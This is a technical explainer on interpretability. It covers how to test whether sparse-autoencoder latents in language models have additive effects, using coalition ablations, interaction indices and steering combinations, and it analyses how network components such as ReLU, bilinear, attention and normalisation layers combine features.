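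Testing whether two components' effects add requires a run that removes both. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which GPT-2 Small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing "Mary". Removing them lowers the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. When the backups are removed as well, the damage is 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. More generally, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) points out that an explanation may agree with every experiment that changes one place in the network and still wrongly predict the result of changing two heads at once.

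### Removing random subsets of latents

Ma and colleagues extend the test from two latents to 16. They use this procedure for each prompt:

1. Take the activation vector $h$ at one layer and token position, and select the 16 latents with the largest activations.
2. Choose a random subset $S$ of these latents to keep, giving each a 50% chance. Such a subset is a *coalition*, a term from game theory.
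3. Subtract the contributions of the other selected latents, where $z_i$ is a latent's activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction:

$$\tilde h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i$$

4. Run the remaining layers and record a readout $g(S)$, such as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.
5. Repeat this for 384 coalitions, fit models of $g$ to 256 of them, and test the models on the other 128.

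The first-order model is a weighted sum with a constant and one coefficient per latent, 17 numbers in all. The pairwise model adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs of latents.

The subtraction leaves the SAE's reconstruction error and all the weaker latents in place, so keeping all 16 latents leaves the original vector unchanged. Rebuilding the vector from the kept latents alone would discard everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the experiment would then test the SAE's approximation rather than the model's own activation.

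The altered vectors are constructed as sums, so any interaction in the readout must come from computation after the chosen layer. If an earlier layer has already combined "star" and "coffee", and the SAE has a latent for the result, that latent is another candidate for the 16, and the experiment can't show how it arose.

### The SAE Additivity Residual

The *SAE Additivity Residual* (SAR) is the share of the readout's variance across coalitions that the best model of a given order leaves unexplained:

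$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g - g_r)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

Here $g_r$ is the best approximation whose terms each involve at most $r$ latents. $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is what remains after the best weighted sum, and $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ is what remains after terms for pairs of latents are added.

Take two latents, with a readout of 0 when neither is kept, 1 when either is kept alone and 3 when both are. The mean is 1.25, the variance is 1.1875 and the interaction contrast is $3 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 1$. The best weighted sum is $-0.25 + 1.5a + 1.5b$, which misses each of the four values by 0.25. The mean squared error is therefore $0.0625$, or $1/16$, and

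$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{1}{16 \times 1.1875} \approx 5.3\%$$

The weighted sum explains almost 95% of the variance, although the interaction is as large as the effect of either latent alone. For comparison, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is 33% for AND and OR, and 100% for XOR.

With more latents, the residual adds up the interactions in every group of latents. If each latent has a probability $p$ of staying in, independently of the others, then

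$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(g)} \sum_{|B| > r} \big[p(1-p)\big]^{|B|} \big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_B g]\big)^2$$

The sum covers every set $B$ of more than $r$ latents. For a pair, $\Delta_B g$ is the interaction contrast. For three latents, it is the contrast of two of them when the third is kept, minus their contrast when it is removed. The expectation averages each contrast over random backgrounds, meaning the other latents left in place. We square each average, multiply it by a weight that depends on the size of $B$, and divide the total by the variance. At $p = 1/2$, the weight is 1/16 for a pair and 1/64 for a set of three.

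In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) use a majority vote among three people as an example in which a pair's contrasts cancel completely. At $p = 1/2$, the contrast for two voters is equally likely to be +1 (when the third votes no) or −1 (when the third votes yes). $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is 25%, and adding pair terms doesn't reduce it because the whole interaction is in the group of three.

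A small residual also doesn't mean that effects measured one at a time will add up. If 16 latents each raise the readout by 1 when kept alone, and every pair adds another 0.1, then keeping all 16 raises it by 16 + 12 = 28. Removing a single latent from the full set lowers the readout by 2.5, so adding up the 16 single removals predicts a total of 40. $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is still only 0.6%, because the coefficients of the best weighted sum are average effects over many coalitions, here 1.75 per latent, and these averages account for most of the interaction.

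### How well weighted sums predict the readout

Ma and colleagues found a positive median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ across prompts in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they tested, whereas control readouts that were linear in the activation vector gave zero to within rounding error. A transformer would be unlikely to give exactly zero, so the sizes of the medians are more informative. At the main layer they examined in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the median ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% over six behaviours, including copying a name, recalling a fact and choosing a pronoun.

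Adding pairwise terms improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of these three models and six behaviours. Average *rank fidelity*, the rank correlation between predicted and actual readouts on coalitions not used for fitting, rose from 0.978 to 0.996. When the first-order model's predictions were used to choose the held-out coalition with the highest readout, the chosen coalition's actual readout fell short of the true best by an average of 2.7% of the readout's range. With the pairwise model, the average shortfall was 0.5%.

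The pairwise model has eight times as many coefficients, which might help regardless of what they represent. To check this, the researchers replaced the 120 pairs with 120 groups of three, chosen at random from the 560 possible, and fitted 50 such models per prompt. The pairwise model beat the typical replacement in all 18 combinations, so the improvement isn't just due to having more coefficients.

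If anything, the experiment understates how much pairs explain. Fitting 137 coefficients to 256 coalitions leaves considerable error in the coefficients, which adds to the held-out residual. With $k$ coefficients and $n$ observations, least squares typically inflates the residual by a factor of about

$$1 + \frac{k}{n - k - 1}$$

if the unexplained part behaves like random noise. The factor is 2.2 for the pairwise model and 1.07 for the first-order one. The reported pairwise residuals fit this formula closely: 3.1%, 1.5%, 1.1% and 0.9% with 160, 192, 224 and 256 coalitions are what we would expect if the true figure were about 0.4%.

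How accurately an SAE reconstructs activations is a poor predictor of whether its latents have additive effects. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B and counted how often the first-order model predicted the wrong direction of change in the readout. Across prompts, these mistakes had a correlation of between 0.27 and 0.43 with $\mathrm{SAR}_1$, depending on the behaviour, but between −0.11 and −0.01 with reconstruction error. The weak correlation with reconstruction error makes sense because the intervention leaves that error in the vector.

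### Comparing latents with mixtures of latents

A low $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ could mean that SAE latents are good units for describing the later computation, or only that this computation is nearly linear whatever units we choose. To distinguish these explanations, Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into 16 mixtures and removed random subsets of the mixtures instead. With three contributions $\delta_i = z_i d_i$, one such set of mixtures is

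$$\tfrac13(2\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 2\delta_3), \quad \tfrac13(2\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 - \delta_3), \quad \tfrac13(-\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 + 2\delta_3)$$

The mixtures have the same total as the original contributions and span the same directions. Removing random subsets of them also moves the activation vector by the same mean squared distance as removing random subsets of the originals, so the rotated version isn't a stronger intervention.

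The SAE's own latents had a lower median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.0218 for latents and 0.1196 for mixtures. But the difference was sometimes tiny. When Mistral-7B had to compare two numbers, the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the latents did better on only 54% of prompts.

Later layers may respond to each latent separately but not in proportion to its strength, which could explain the advantage. Keeping or removing a whole latent tests only two levels of it, so a curved response to it doesn't count as an interaction. A mixture spreads the latent over several parts, and the same curvature then appears as an interaction between those parts. If this explanation is right, the latents are better units than the mixtures.

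But the mixtures may also produce stranger activations. With half of the 16 mixtures removed, about one latent in six ends up with a negative amount, which never happens in real text. Removing only half of each mixture would almost eliminate these negative amounts, so repeating the comparison that way would show whether they account for the gap.

The residual fell between an early and a late layer in eight of nine comparisons. In Mistral-7B, for example, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ for name copying fell from 17.7% at layer 8 to 2.0% at layer 24. The exception was name copying in Llama-3.1 8B, where the residual rose from 20.0% to 25.6%. The share of the residual that pairs could explain rose in all nine comparisons. Mixtures also showed the fall in eight of nine comparisons, so at least part of the trend arises because fewer layers remain after a late layer to create interactions.

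### Combining steering directions

Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B with 1,024 combinations of 16 directions, each for a different layer, on exam questions from MMLU-Pro. They fitted the models to half of the combinations. On the other half, the pairwise model raised rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779.

The weighted sum did much worse here than in the removal experiments, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because steering was measured by the share of questions answered correctly and most of the removal experiments used logit differences. Suppose two directions add perfectly in logits, but changing an answer takes both of them. Whether the answer is correct is then an AND of the two directions, with a residual of 33%. Averaging over 1,400 questions smooths out some of these thresholds, but measuring the logits of the correct answers would show how much of the interaction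 comes from the thresholds.

The benefit of adding pairwise terms also varied by subject. Rank fidelity rose from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry but fell in four of the 14 subjects. In law, the held-out residual rose from 77% to 93%. The pairwise model contains the first-order model, so this rise comes from errors in estimating the extra coefficients rather than from an absence of interactions.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found another case of effects that don't add. They steered Gemma-2-9B to answer from a supplied document when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training. Steering with one latent sometimes corrected more answers than steering with all the latents chosen by a standard method. This rules out additivity in the number of corrected answers, since no latent can correct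 fewer than zero. It doesn't rule out additivity in logits, because a latent that pushes towards the wrong answer also corrects zero answers but would cancel part of the others' effect if logits added. A more selective set of eight latents did better than any of its members alone.

Joint steering also moves the vector further than steering in one direction, so a readout that levels off at large distances can look like an interaction between particular features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shows how to allow for this. In a Qwen model, several directions of length 1 had a sum of length 1.91, so adding each at a strength of 500 moved the vector by about 955, roughly as far as adding one at a strength of 1,000. The experiment also used random directions as a control. If two random directions of the same lengths give a similar contrast, the interaction is not specific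 to the features.

### Choosing which backgrounds count

Game theorists have studied the same averaging problem, with players in place of latents and the value of a coalition in place of the readout. Their *interaction indices* score each pair by averaging its contrast over backgrounds, whereas SAR measures the combined importance of all interactions above a given order. The two are closely related. Marichal and Mathonet derived the share of variance that the best approximation of a given order explains, and SAR is one minus that share.

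The best-known example is the Shapley interaction index. For latents $i$ and $j$ among $d$ latents, it is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(d - |T| - 2)!}{(d-1)!}\, \Delta_{ij}\, g(T)$$

where $T$ runs over every subset of the other latents and $\Delta_{ij}\,g(T)$ is the contrast when exactly those in $T$ are also kept. The fraction gives each background *size* the same total weight. SAR's pairwise terms at $p = 1/2$ use the Banzhaf interaction index, which gives each *background* the same weight. There are far more backgrounds of medium size, so these dominate. With 16 latents, the weights are:

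| Other latents kept | Shapley | Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.7% | 0.006% |
| 7 of 14 | 6.7% | 20.9% |
| All 14 | 6.7% | 0.006% |

The last row is closest to normal operation. If two latents interact only when the other 14 are all present, the Shapley index gives that contrast a thousand times as much weight as the Banzhaf index does.

The choice of index can even decide whether a pair seems to interact. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) considers a team of 11 people in which each person contributes 1 unit of work, each pair loses 0.1 through friction, and a person working alone produces nothing. The contrast for two people is +1.9 with nobody else present, −1.1 with one other person, and −0.1 with two or more. The Shapley index averages these to exactly zero, while the Banzhaf index gives −0.11, close to the −0.1 due to friction alone. The paper proposes an index based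 on the best pairwise fit under Shapley weights, which gives −0.09.

Marichal and Mathonet also show that the Shapley index is the average of the Banzhaf-type index over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. Investigators can therefore test how much the weighting matters by repeating the experiment with different values of $p$, the chance of keeping each latent. A high $p$ is the natural choice for studying the model near its normal state.

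### Interactions that arise in later layers

A non-zero contrast shows that the later computation combines two latents, but not where or why. The model may have learned to combine the features, or a later component may compensate for the removal, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports another case in the same circuit, using attention head outputs from a prompt about different people as replacements. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the outputs of the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's heads had also been replaced.

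Smaller interventions help distinguish gradual curvature from an abrupt switch. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth readout, the interaction between two changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to the activation vector satisfies

$$|I| \le \lVert \delta_1 \rVert \, \lVert \delta_2 \rVert \, C$$

where $C$ is the greatest curvature of the readout over the range of the changes. If the curvature is roughly constant, halving both changes reduces the contrast to a quarter, while the separate effects only halve. Ma and colleagues found that removing half of each contribution lowered $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ in eight of nine cases, which fits gradual curvature. An interaction that shrinks only as fast as the separate effects suggests a sharp bend, such as a ReLU cutoff close to the original activation.

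The contrast in the activation vector is zero at the layer of the intervention, so the investigator can locate the interaction by computing the contrast after each later layer and finding where it first becomes nonzero. Holding later components fixed tests for compensation. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads but kept the outputs of the identified backup heads at their original values, the model's preference for the correct name fell sharply. If fixing later components in this way makes a contrast disappear, compensation probably caused the contrast.

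### Activations the model never produces

Removing latents can create combinations that no text would produce, such as "dog" without "animal", and a contrast computed from them may be irrelevant to the model's normal behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three common intervention methods, including SAE reconstruction, and found that all three shifted the distribution. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, even when the output looks as expected.

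Changing less of the vector reduces this risk. Ma and colleagues raised the chance of keeping each latent to 75%, so an average of 12 of the 16 remained. Pairs still improved rank fidelity in all nine cases they checked. The interactions are therefore less likely to result only from removing half of the strongest latents.

Interventions can be too small to test whether effects add, because any smooth function looks additive if the changes are small enough. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* used gradients, which measure the readout's sensitivity to tiny changes, to predict the effect of removing single latents. Where the removal had any effect, the prediction had the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases. But the gradient prediction for removing several latents is always the sum of the predictions for each one, so success with single latents isn't evidence that the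 actual effects add. An investigator should therefore report the contrast at several strengths, up to full removal. Using several readouts also helps, because if removing two latents disrupts the model's predictions for unrelated words too, the activation has probably moved too far from normal.

### Readouts and labels

The same intervention can give different contrasts in logits and probabilities, so researchers who claim that two features interact have to state which readout they used. Smaller interventions make a probability or accuracy score less likely to reach its floor or ceiling. Recording logits, probabilities and activations at later layers shows whether the interaction exists before the logits are converted to probabilities.

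The residual doesn't depend on how the latents are labelled, but a conclusion such as "star interacts with coffee" does. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce in Llama 3.1 Anthropic's work on interpreting SAE latents and steering with them. They could steer the model, but success depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context, and latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart. Researchers usually label a latent from the text that activates it, so the label may not describe what changing the latent does.

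To check a latent's label, the investigator can change the latent by several small amounts and record the logits of several groups of words. Weakening a "coffee" latent should gradually lower the logits of coffee-related words and have little effect on those of words about coffins. If the expected change appears only at one large intervention strength, or equally in unrelated words, the label is doubtful.

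Splitting causes a subtler problem, because two latents may represent parts of the same feature. Suppose either latent is enough to make the model treat a text as being about coffee. Removing one then has no effect and removing both has a large one, which gives the same contrast as an OR. The latents interact, but perhaps only because the model's response to the total strength of a single feature levels off. If so, the readout should depend only on the sum of the two contributions, and reducing that sum by a given amount should have the same effect however the reduction is divided between the latents.

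## Finding the interaction in the network's weights

An intervention can show that two features interact somewhere after a given layer, but not how the network combines them. To find that out, an investigator has to look at the weights. Only a few kinds of component can produce an interaction, and each does so differently.

### How each component combines two features

Suppose the vector entering a component is $h = a\,d_1 + b\,d_2$, where $a$ and $b$ are on/off features. A linear map $W$ turns this into $a\,Wd_1 + b\,Wd_2$, which is still a sum of one term per feature. More generally, the interaction contrast of the output is $W$ times that of the input, so a linear map can pass on or discard an earlier interaction but can't create one.

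A ReLU neuron can create one, depending on where its threshold lies. Here are the outputs of a neuron that gives both features a weight of 1:

| Bias | Neither | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | Both | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a bias of −1, the neuron computes AND. With a bias of 0 or −2, its input never crosses the threshold, and the contrast is zero. Other active features shift the input as the bias does. If a third feature adds 1 to the AND neuron's input, the neuron behaves as if its bias were 0, and the interaction disappears. The weights of a ReLU neuron therefore show which features could interact there, but whether they do depends on which other features are active.

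A gated neuron multiplies two projections of the same vector. In the simplest version, called *bilinear*, its output is $(w \cdot h)(v \cdot h)$. Writing $w_1$ for $w \cdot d_1$, and so on, this is

$$(w_1 a + w_2 b)(v_1 a + v_2 b) = w_1 v_1 a^2 + w_2 v_2 b^2 + (w_1 v_2 + w_2 v_1)\,ab$$

The contrast is $w_1 v_2 + w_2 v_1$, and other active features don't change it. It can be zero even when both projections contain both features. For example, $(a + b)(a - b) = a^2 - b^2$ has no $ab$ term. Most current models apply a nonlinear function to one of the two projections before multiplying them, which makes the contrast depend on the other features again.

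Attention multiplies vectors from two token positions. The score that one position (the query) gives another (the key) is

$$s = h_q^\top W_{QK}\, h_k$$

A feature with direction $d_1$ at the query and one with direction $d_2$ at the key together contribute $d_1^\top W_{QK}\, d_2$ to the attention score. This number is their contrast, and it can be positive, negative or zero. Two features at the same position contribute to the score additively.

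The head then applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. This creates further interactions. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens. The first has a score of 0, and the second has a score of +2 if the query and key features are both on and −2 otherwise. The second token then gets 88% of the attention if both features are on and 12% otherwise. The head multiplies this share by the information it copies from the token, so a third feature, in the copied information, also interacts with the first two.

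Normalisation makes features interact by dividing them all by a shared length. If $b$ makes the vector longer, normalisation shrinks the component of $a$ along with everything else already in the vector, so this interaction isn't specific to $a$ and $b$.

### Reading feature pairs from a bilinear layer

In a bilinear layer, an investigator can calculate the interaction for every pair of features without running the model. Suppose neuron $k$ has projections $w_k$ and $v_k$ and adds its activation times a vector $p_k$ to the layer's output. Along an output direction $u$, the layer produces

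$$\sum_k (u \cdot p_k)(w_k \cdot h)(v_k \cdot h) = h^\top Q\, h, \qquad Q = \sum_k (u \cdot p_k)\, w_k v_k^\top$$

Each entry of the output has one such matrix. Stacked, these matrices form a three-way tensor, with one index for the output and two for the inputs. Since $Q_{ij}$ and $Q_{ji}$ multiply the same product of inputs, we can replace each by their average without changing the result. The interaction between two features with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ and activations $z_i$ and $z_j$ then contributes $2\,z_i z_j\, d_i^\top Q\, d_j$.

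In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied this to a six-layer language model trained on simple children's stories, using SAEs to supply the input and output directions. One output latent fired on words such as "not" and "never" and made positive words such as "good" more likely. Its strongest interactions paired input latents for negation with input latents that make negative words such as "bad" more likely. Latents of the same kind hardly interacted with each other, so the output latent needed one of each, much like an AND. If "bad" is likely in a given context, adding "not" therefore shifts the prediction towards "good".

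They also broke $Q$ into eigenvectors $e_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which turns the output into a weighted sum of squares:

$$h^\top Q\, h = \sum_i \lambda_i (e_i \cdot h)^2$$

The product of $a$ and $b$ is a difference of two squares, one for $a + b$ and one for $a - b$, as in the earlier formula for $xy$. If the directions of $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and are at right angles, their product therefore takes two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign. The squares cancel when only one feature is on, and only the first remains when both are on. The negation latent had almost this pattern, with two outlying eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. These two terms alone correlated with the latent's activation at 0.66, and at 0.76 on inputs where the latent was active.

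Pearce and colleagues say they hand-picked this example, but a few eigenvectors were also enough for many other latents. In three language models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most output latents. The correlation was measured only on inputs where the latent was active, so it doesn't show how often the approximation would predict activity where there was none. A few eigenvectors can still involve many interacting pairs of features, because the square for a single eigenvector contains a product for every two features that the eigenvector overlaps with.

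A test with a known answer is more reassuring. The researchers trained a bilinear classifier to recognise whether an image resembled either a particular handwritten "1" or its negative. From the weights alone, they found one dominant eigenvector, and it matched the target image. But the rule suits this method unusually well, because the square of an input's projection onto that eigenvector is large for both the target image and its negative.

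The exact decomposition requires a bilinear layer, so it doesn't apply directly to the gated layers in most current models. In the researchers' experiments, bilinear layers reached the same loss as standard gated layers for the same training time, and a slightly worse loss for the same amount of data. Developers could therefore make these interactions easier to read with little effect on performance, at least at the scale of those experiments.

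### The linear interaction assumption

An ordinary ReLU layer has no fixed interaction coefficient. An alternative is to assume that features don't interact and measure how badly the assumption fails. The *linear interaction assumption* holds that the non-linear parts of a network act on each feature almost separately, so that the ReLU of a sum of features is close to the sum of their ReLUs. The linear representation hypothesis concerns only how a vector stores features, so it can be true even if this assumption is false.

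To complete the prompt "The first letter of January is", the model has to find "January", extract its first letter and move it to the final position. A dictionary might reconstruct every activation perfectly and include a latent for "J" at that position, but still not show how "first letter" and "January" together produced the "J".

Two measures of such failures were first proposed without results. The one for ReLU neurons divides the smaller of two features' contributions to a neuron's input by the larger, and averages this ratio over the data. The one for attention measures how far a feature pair's query–key coefficient is from the average across features.

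The ReLU measure can be high even when there is no interaction. If two features add 1 and 0.9 to a neuron whose input is already 5, the ratio is 0.9 but the contrast is 0. The measure is better suited to its original purpose of finding out how far off a simple worst-case estimate of the neuron's output could be.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tested a related measure on a language model with 33 million parameters. For each token and neuron, the measure identifies the *dominant* feature, which contributes most to the neuron's input. It then scores every other feature by multiplying the size of its contribution by the length of the neuron's output vector. Like the ratio, this score bounds the error from ignoring the other features but doesn't measure a contrast.

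On average, the dominant feature supplied 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the remaining contributions, which raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. With one setting of the penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

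The penalty changed the crosscoder's features but not the model's weights, so it can't have removed any interactions from the model. The standard crosscoder may have split up units that the neurons respond to as a whole. Or the penalised crosscoder may have learned compound features, which would also allow one feature to dominate each neuron. The new features were about as easy to interpret as the old ones, which fits both explanations. Checking whether the new features represent narrower combinations would help decide between the two.

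The researchers also calculated Shapley–Taylor indices, which average actual contrasts in a neuron's output over different backgrounds. The penalty shifted most of the output from pairs of features to single features on this measure too, which is better evidence that the new features interact less. For attention, they calculated only query–key coefficients, and in their example one pair was much stronger than all the others. They have no equivalent measure for normalisation.

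### Features spread over many neurons

Many SAE latents in MLP layers have directions spread over many neurons. *Some additional SAE thoughts* explains why this seemed to rule out much non-linear computation. A feature of length 1 spread evenly over 100 neurons changes each neuron's input by only 0.1. Over such a small range, each neuron's response is nearly linear, so the sum of the 100 responses is nearly linear too.

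The same argument applies to interactions. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is 0.5 and each of two features lowers it by 0.1. The outputs are 0.5 with neither feature, 0.4 with either one alone and 0.3 with both, so the contrast is zero. The contrast is also zero for any weighted sum of 100 such neurons.

The post's author later rejected the argument because the features can be longer. A feature 10 times as long changes every neuron's input by 1, as much as a feature of length 1 in a single neuron would. In the example, the outputs then become 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the contrast is 0.5. The length only has to grow with the square root of the number of neurons.

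In the author's simulations, spreading each feature over more neurons made room for more features but increased interference, so fewer features could be active at once before the response to any one of them became nearly linear.

Whether a readout is linear also depends on the signs of the weights. If a feature raises half the neurons by $t$ and lowers the other half by $t$, a readout along the feature's own direction is proportional to $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$, which is linear however strong the feature is. The author concluded that features that make new information available should have mostly positive or mostly negative weights.

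That conclusion depends on reading along the same direction, and later layers can use other weights. Four ReLU neurons without biases are enough for an exact AND, even though each feature raises two of them and lowers the other two:

| Weights for $a$ and $b$ | Readout weight | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, −1 | −½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | −½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
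| −1, −1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Readout** | | **0** | **0** | **1** |

### Many ANDs from shared neurons

A network doesn't need a separate neuron for every AND. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are on. They read the AND of two features by averaging the neurons connected to both.

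Suppose there are 10,000 features and 8,000 neurons, and each neuron has a 5% chance of being connected to each feature. Any two features then share about 20 neurons. With four features on, the expected readouts are:

| Features on | Expected readout |
| --- | --- |
| Both in the pair, and two others | 1.10 |
| One in the pair, and three others | 0.15 |
| Neither in the pair, and four others | 0.01 |

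One layer of 8,000 neurons can therefore approximate about 50 million ANDs. The approximation holds on average, but with so many pairs some readouts will be badly wrong. Keeping every error small takes more neurons.

Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed for $m$ features grows no faster than $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed. The features must be on/off, with a fixed limit on how many are on at once, and each must have its own input. If the inputs are in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly with $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$.

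These results describe how the number of neurons grows with the number of features, and aren't practical estimates. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, $(\log_2 m)^8$ is already about 25 billion. With an allowed error of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the 500 billion needed for one neuron per pair. The true number could be much smaller, since the formula leaves out a constant.

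Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to prove the lower limit mentioned earlier, $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons for $m'$ outputs. Suppose a network design must be able to compute any list of a million ANDs of 10,000 features. Each AND is one of about 50 million pairs and takes about 25.6 bits to specify, so the weights must hold 25.6 million bits in total. At 16 bits per weight, that requires 1.6 million weights, or a square matrix for about 1,260 neurons. Their construction needs only slightly more neurons than the limit, of order $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$, and makes no errors if few features are on at once.

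This limit doesn't apply to the network that computes every AND, which has about $m^2/2$ outputs but uses far fewer than the roughly $m$ neurons the limit would require. This is because the network always computes the same collection of ANDs, so its weights don't have to specify which ones to compute. The separate readout weights for each pair hold that information instead.

Training doesn't always find such shared codes. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The first network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, but later work traced this advantage to a linear term accidentally included in the task. Without that term, training on squared error produced a network that ignored half the features. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more, produced a shared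 code with 5 to 7 neurons per feature and 10 to 12 features per neuron.

Finding a readable AND is also only weak evidence that training produced it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights almost always makes every pairwise AND readable, and suggest that this could explain the XORs Marks found in language models. The XOR was unreadable in Marks's control with shuffled weights, which counts against this explanation. But the theorem may not apply to that control, because it assumes a single layer with on/off features as inputs.

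Interactions are harder to find in the weights when they share neurons. If an AND is spread over 20 neurons that also take part in thousands of other ANDs, an investigator can't find it by looking at any single neuron's weights. They have to choose the two features and the readout first, then add up the contrasts of all the neurons between them.

### What attribution graphs hold fixed

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Most of its edges would be hard to define if effects didn't add, so researchers remove most of the non-linearity before drawing it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this in three steps:

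- They replace the MLP layers with a *transcoder*, a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce what the MLPs output.
- They hold each attention head's pattern at the values it had on the original prompt.
- They do the same for the numbers by which normalisation divides.

They also add back the transcoder's errors, so the replacement reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt. The input to each feature is then the sum of its incoming edges.

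Features can still interact at the next feature's threshold. Suppose a "Starbucks" feature receives 2 from "star" and 3 from "coffee", and outputs its input only if this exceeds 4. Removing either input turns the feature off, so the contrast is 5, even though the graph shows edges of 2 and 3 that look like separate contributions to a total of 5. The edges show what each feature adds to the input of "Starbucks", but not how its activation would change if one were missing.

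Holding attention fixed can hide the most important interaction. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed another "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the option labelled "B", without showing how the model picked that option.

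The researchers tested the graphs by changing features and measuring the effects. The graphs predicted effects a few layers later reasonably well, but effects many layers later much less accurately. This may be partly because the graphs treat attention patterns and normalisation as fixed, while changing a feature in the real model also changes them in later layers.

### Restoring attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing information by writing each attention score as a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and SAE errors:

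$$s = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{(q)} z_j^{(k)}\, d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j + \dots$$

Here $z_i^{(q)}$ is the activation of latent $i$ at the query position, and $z_j^{(k)}$ is the activation of latent $j$ at the key position. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, to find out which scores matter.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded to a key feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed this feature in those heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3 to 10% of the model's heads, possibly because later heads compensated. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

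For a longer name, "Aunt Mary Sue", two interactions contributed to the same attention scores. A "Mary" feature at the query matched a "token after Mary" feature at the key, and an aunt-or-uncle feature at the query matched its counterpart at the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with aunt-or-uncle, were weak. The score was therefore largely a sum of two products, so features can interact within pairs while the contributions of the pairs add.

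In the clearest case, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads had a higher score when "yellow" at the query was paired with "banana" at the key, and a lower score when "red" was paired with "banana". Other heads had the opposite pattern. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the query changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

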